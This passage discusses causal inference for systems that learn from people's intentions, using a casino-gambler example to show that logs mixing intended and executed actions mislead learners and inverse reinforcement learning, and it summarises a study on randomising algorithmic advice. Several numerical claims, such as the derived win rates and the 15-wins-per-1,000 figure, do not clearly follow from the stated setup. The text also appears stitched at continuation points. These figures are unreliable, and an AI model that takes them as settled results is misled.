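A system that uses intentions should record intended and executed actions in separate fields. Suppose the casino's software has switched everyone for a year, but the log contains only the machine each gambler ended up playing. A new learner that treats these as the gamblers' own choices will estimate that gamblers win 45% of the time when they follow their inclination. It will combine this with the 30% from the inspectors' trial and calculate that switching gives a win rate of 15%. It will then recommend that everyone follow their inclination, and the win rate will drop from 45% to 15%. Inverse reinforcement learning would also go wrong on this log, because it would attribute the software's choices to the gamblers.

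The system should also keep randomising a small share of decisions after the original experiment ends. If it randomises one play in ten, gamblers lose about 15 wins per 1,000 plays, and around 50 of those plays will be on the machine the gambler intended to play. Those 50 plays help to explain a falling win rate. Suppose the win rate for switching drops from 45% to 30%. Gamblers who stay with their intended machine will win 10% of the time if the casino has cut all payouts by a third, but 30% if half of the gamblers have changed their habits.

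In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 addressed how people adapt to them. They show that randomising each decision separately gives biased results if earlier advice affects later decisions. Intention-specific randomisation has the same weakness, since a gambler whom software has overruled at random for an evening may not behave like one whom it has overruled every time for a month. They propose randomising people instead, so that some always receive the algorithm's advice, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. Comparing people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it shows how past exposure has changed decisions made without help, which they call the "skilling effect". Wang and Baiocchi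 study advice that people may reject, but the same comparison would show whether a system has changed the intentions it relies on.

Developers should test the learner on demonstrators whose biases differ from those in the training data. The switching policy would score 45% on new gamblers with the usual habits, 30% on gamblers whose leanings have nothing to do with the drink or the lights, and 15% on those who lean towards the better machine. The same test can expose a faulty method of inferring goals. If the usual gamblers and those with opposite leanings both want to win, the method should infer the same goal for both. A method that assumes they all know the odds would infer that the usual gamblers want to lose and those with opposite leanings want to win.

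For similar reasons, designers shouldn't assume that a table of rewards for each intention shows what gamblers' goals are. The usual gamblers and those with opposite leanings have the same goal, but the entries for staying and switching are swapped between their tables. Gamblers with a c of 0 and those with a c of 0.60 have identical tables of wins, yet the first group would want the software to switch them and the second wouldn't. A designer has to learn what gamblers want in some other way, such as asking them which machine they would choose once they know the odds.
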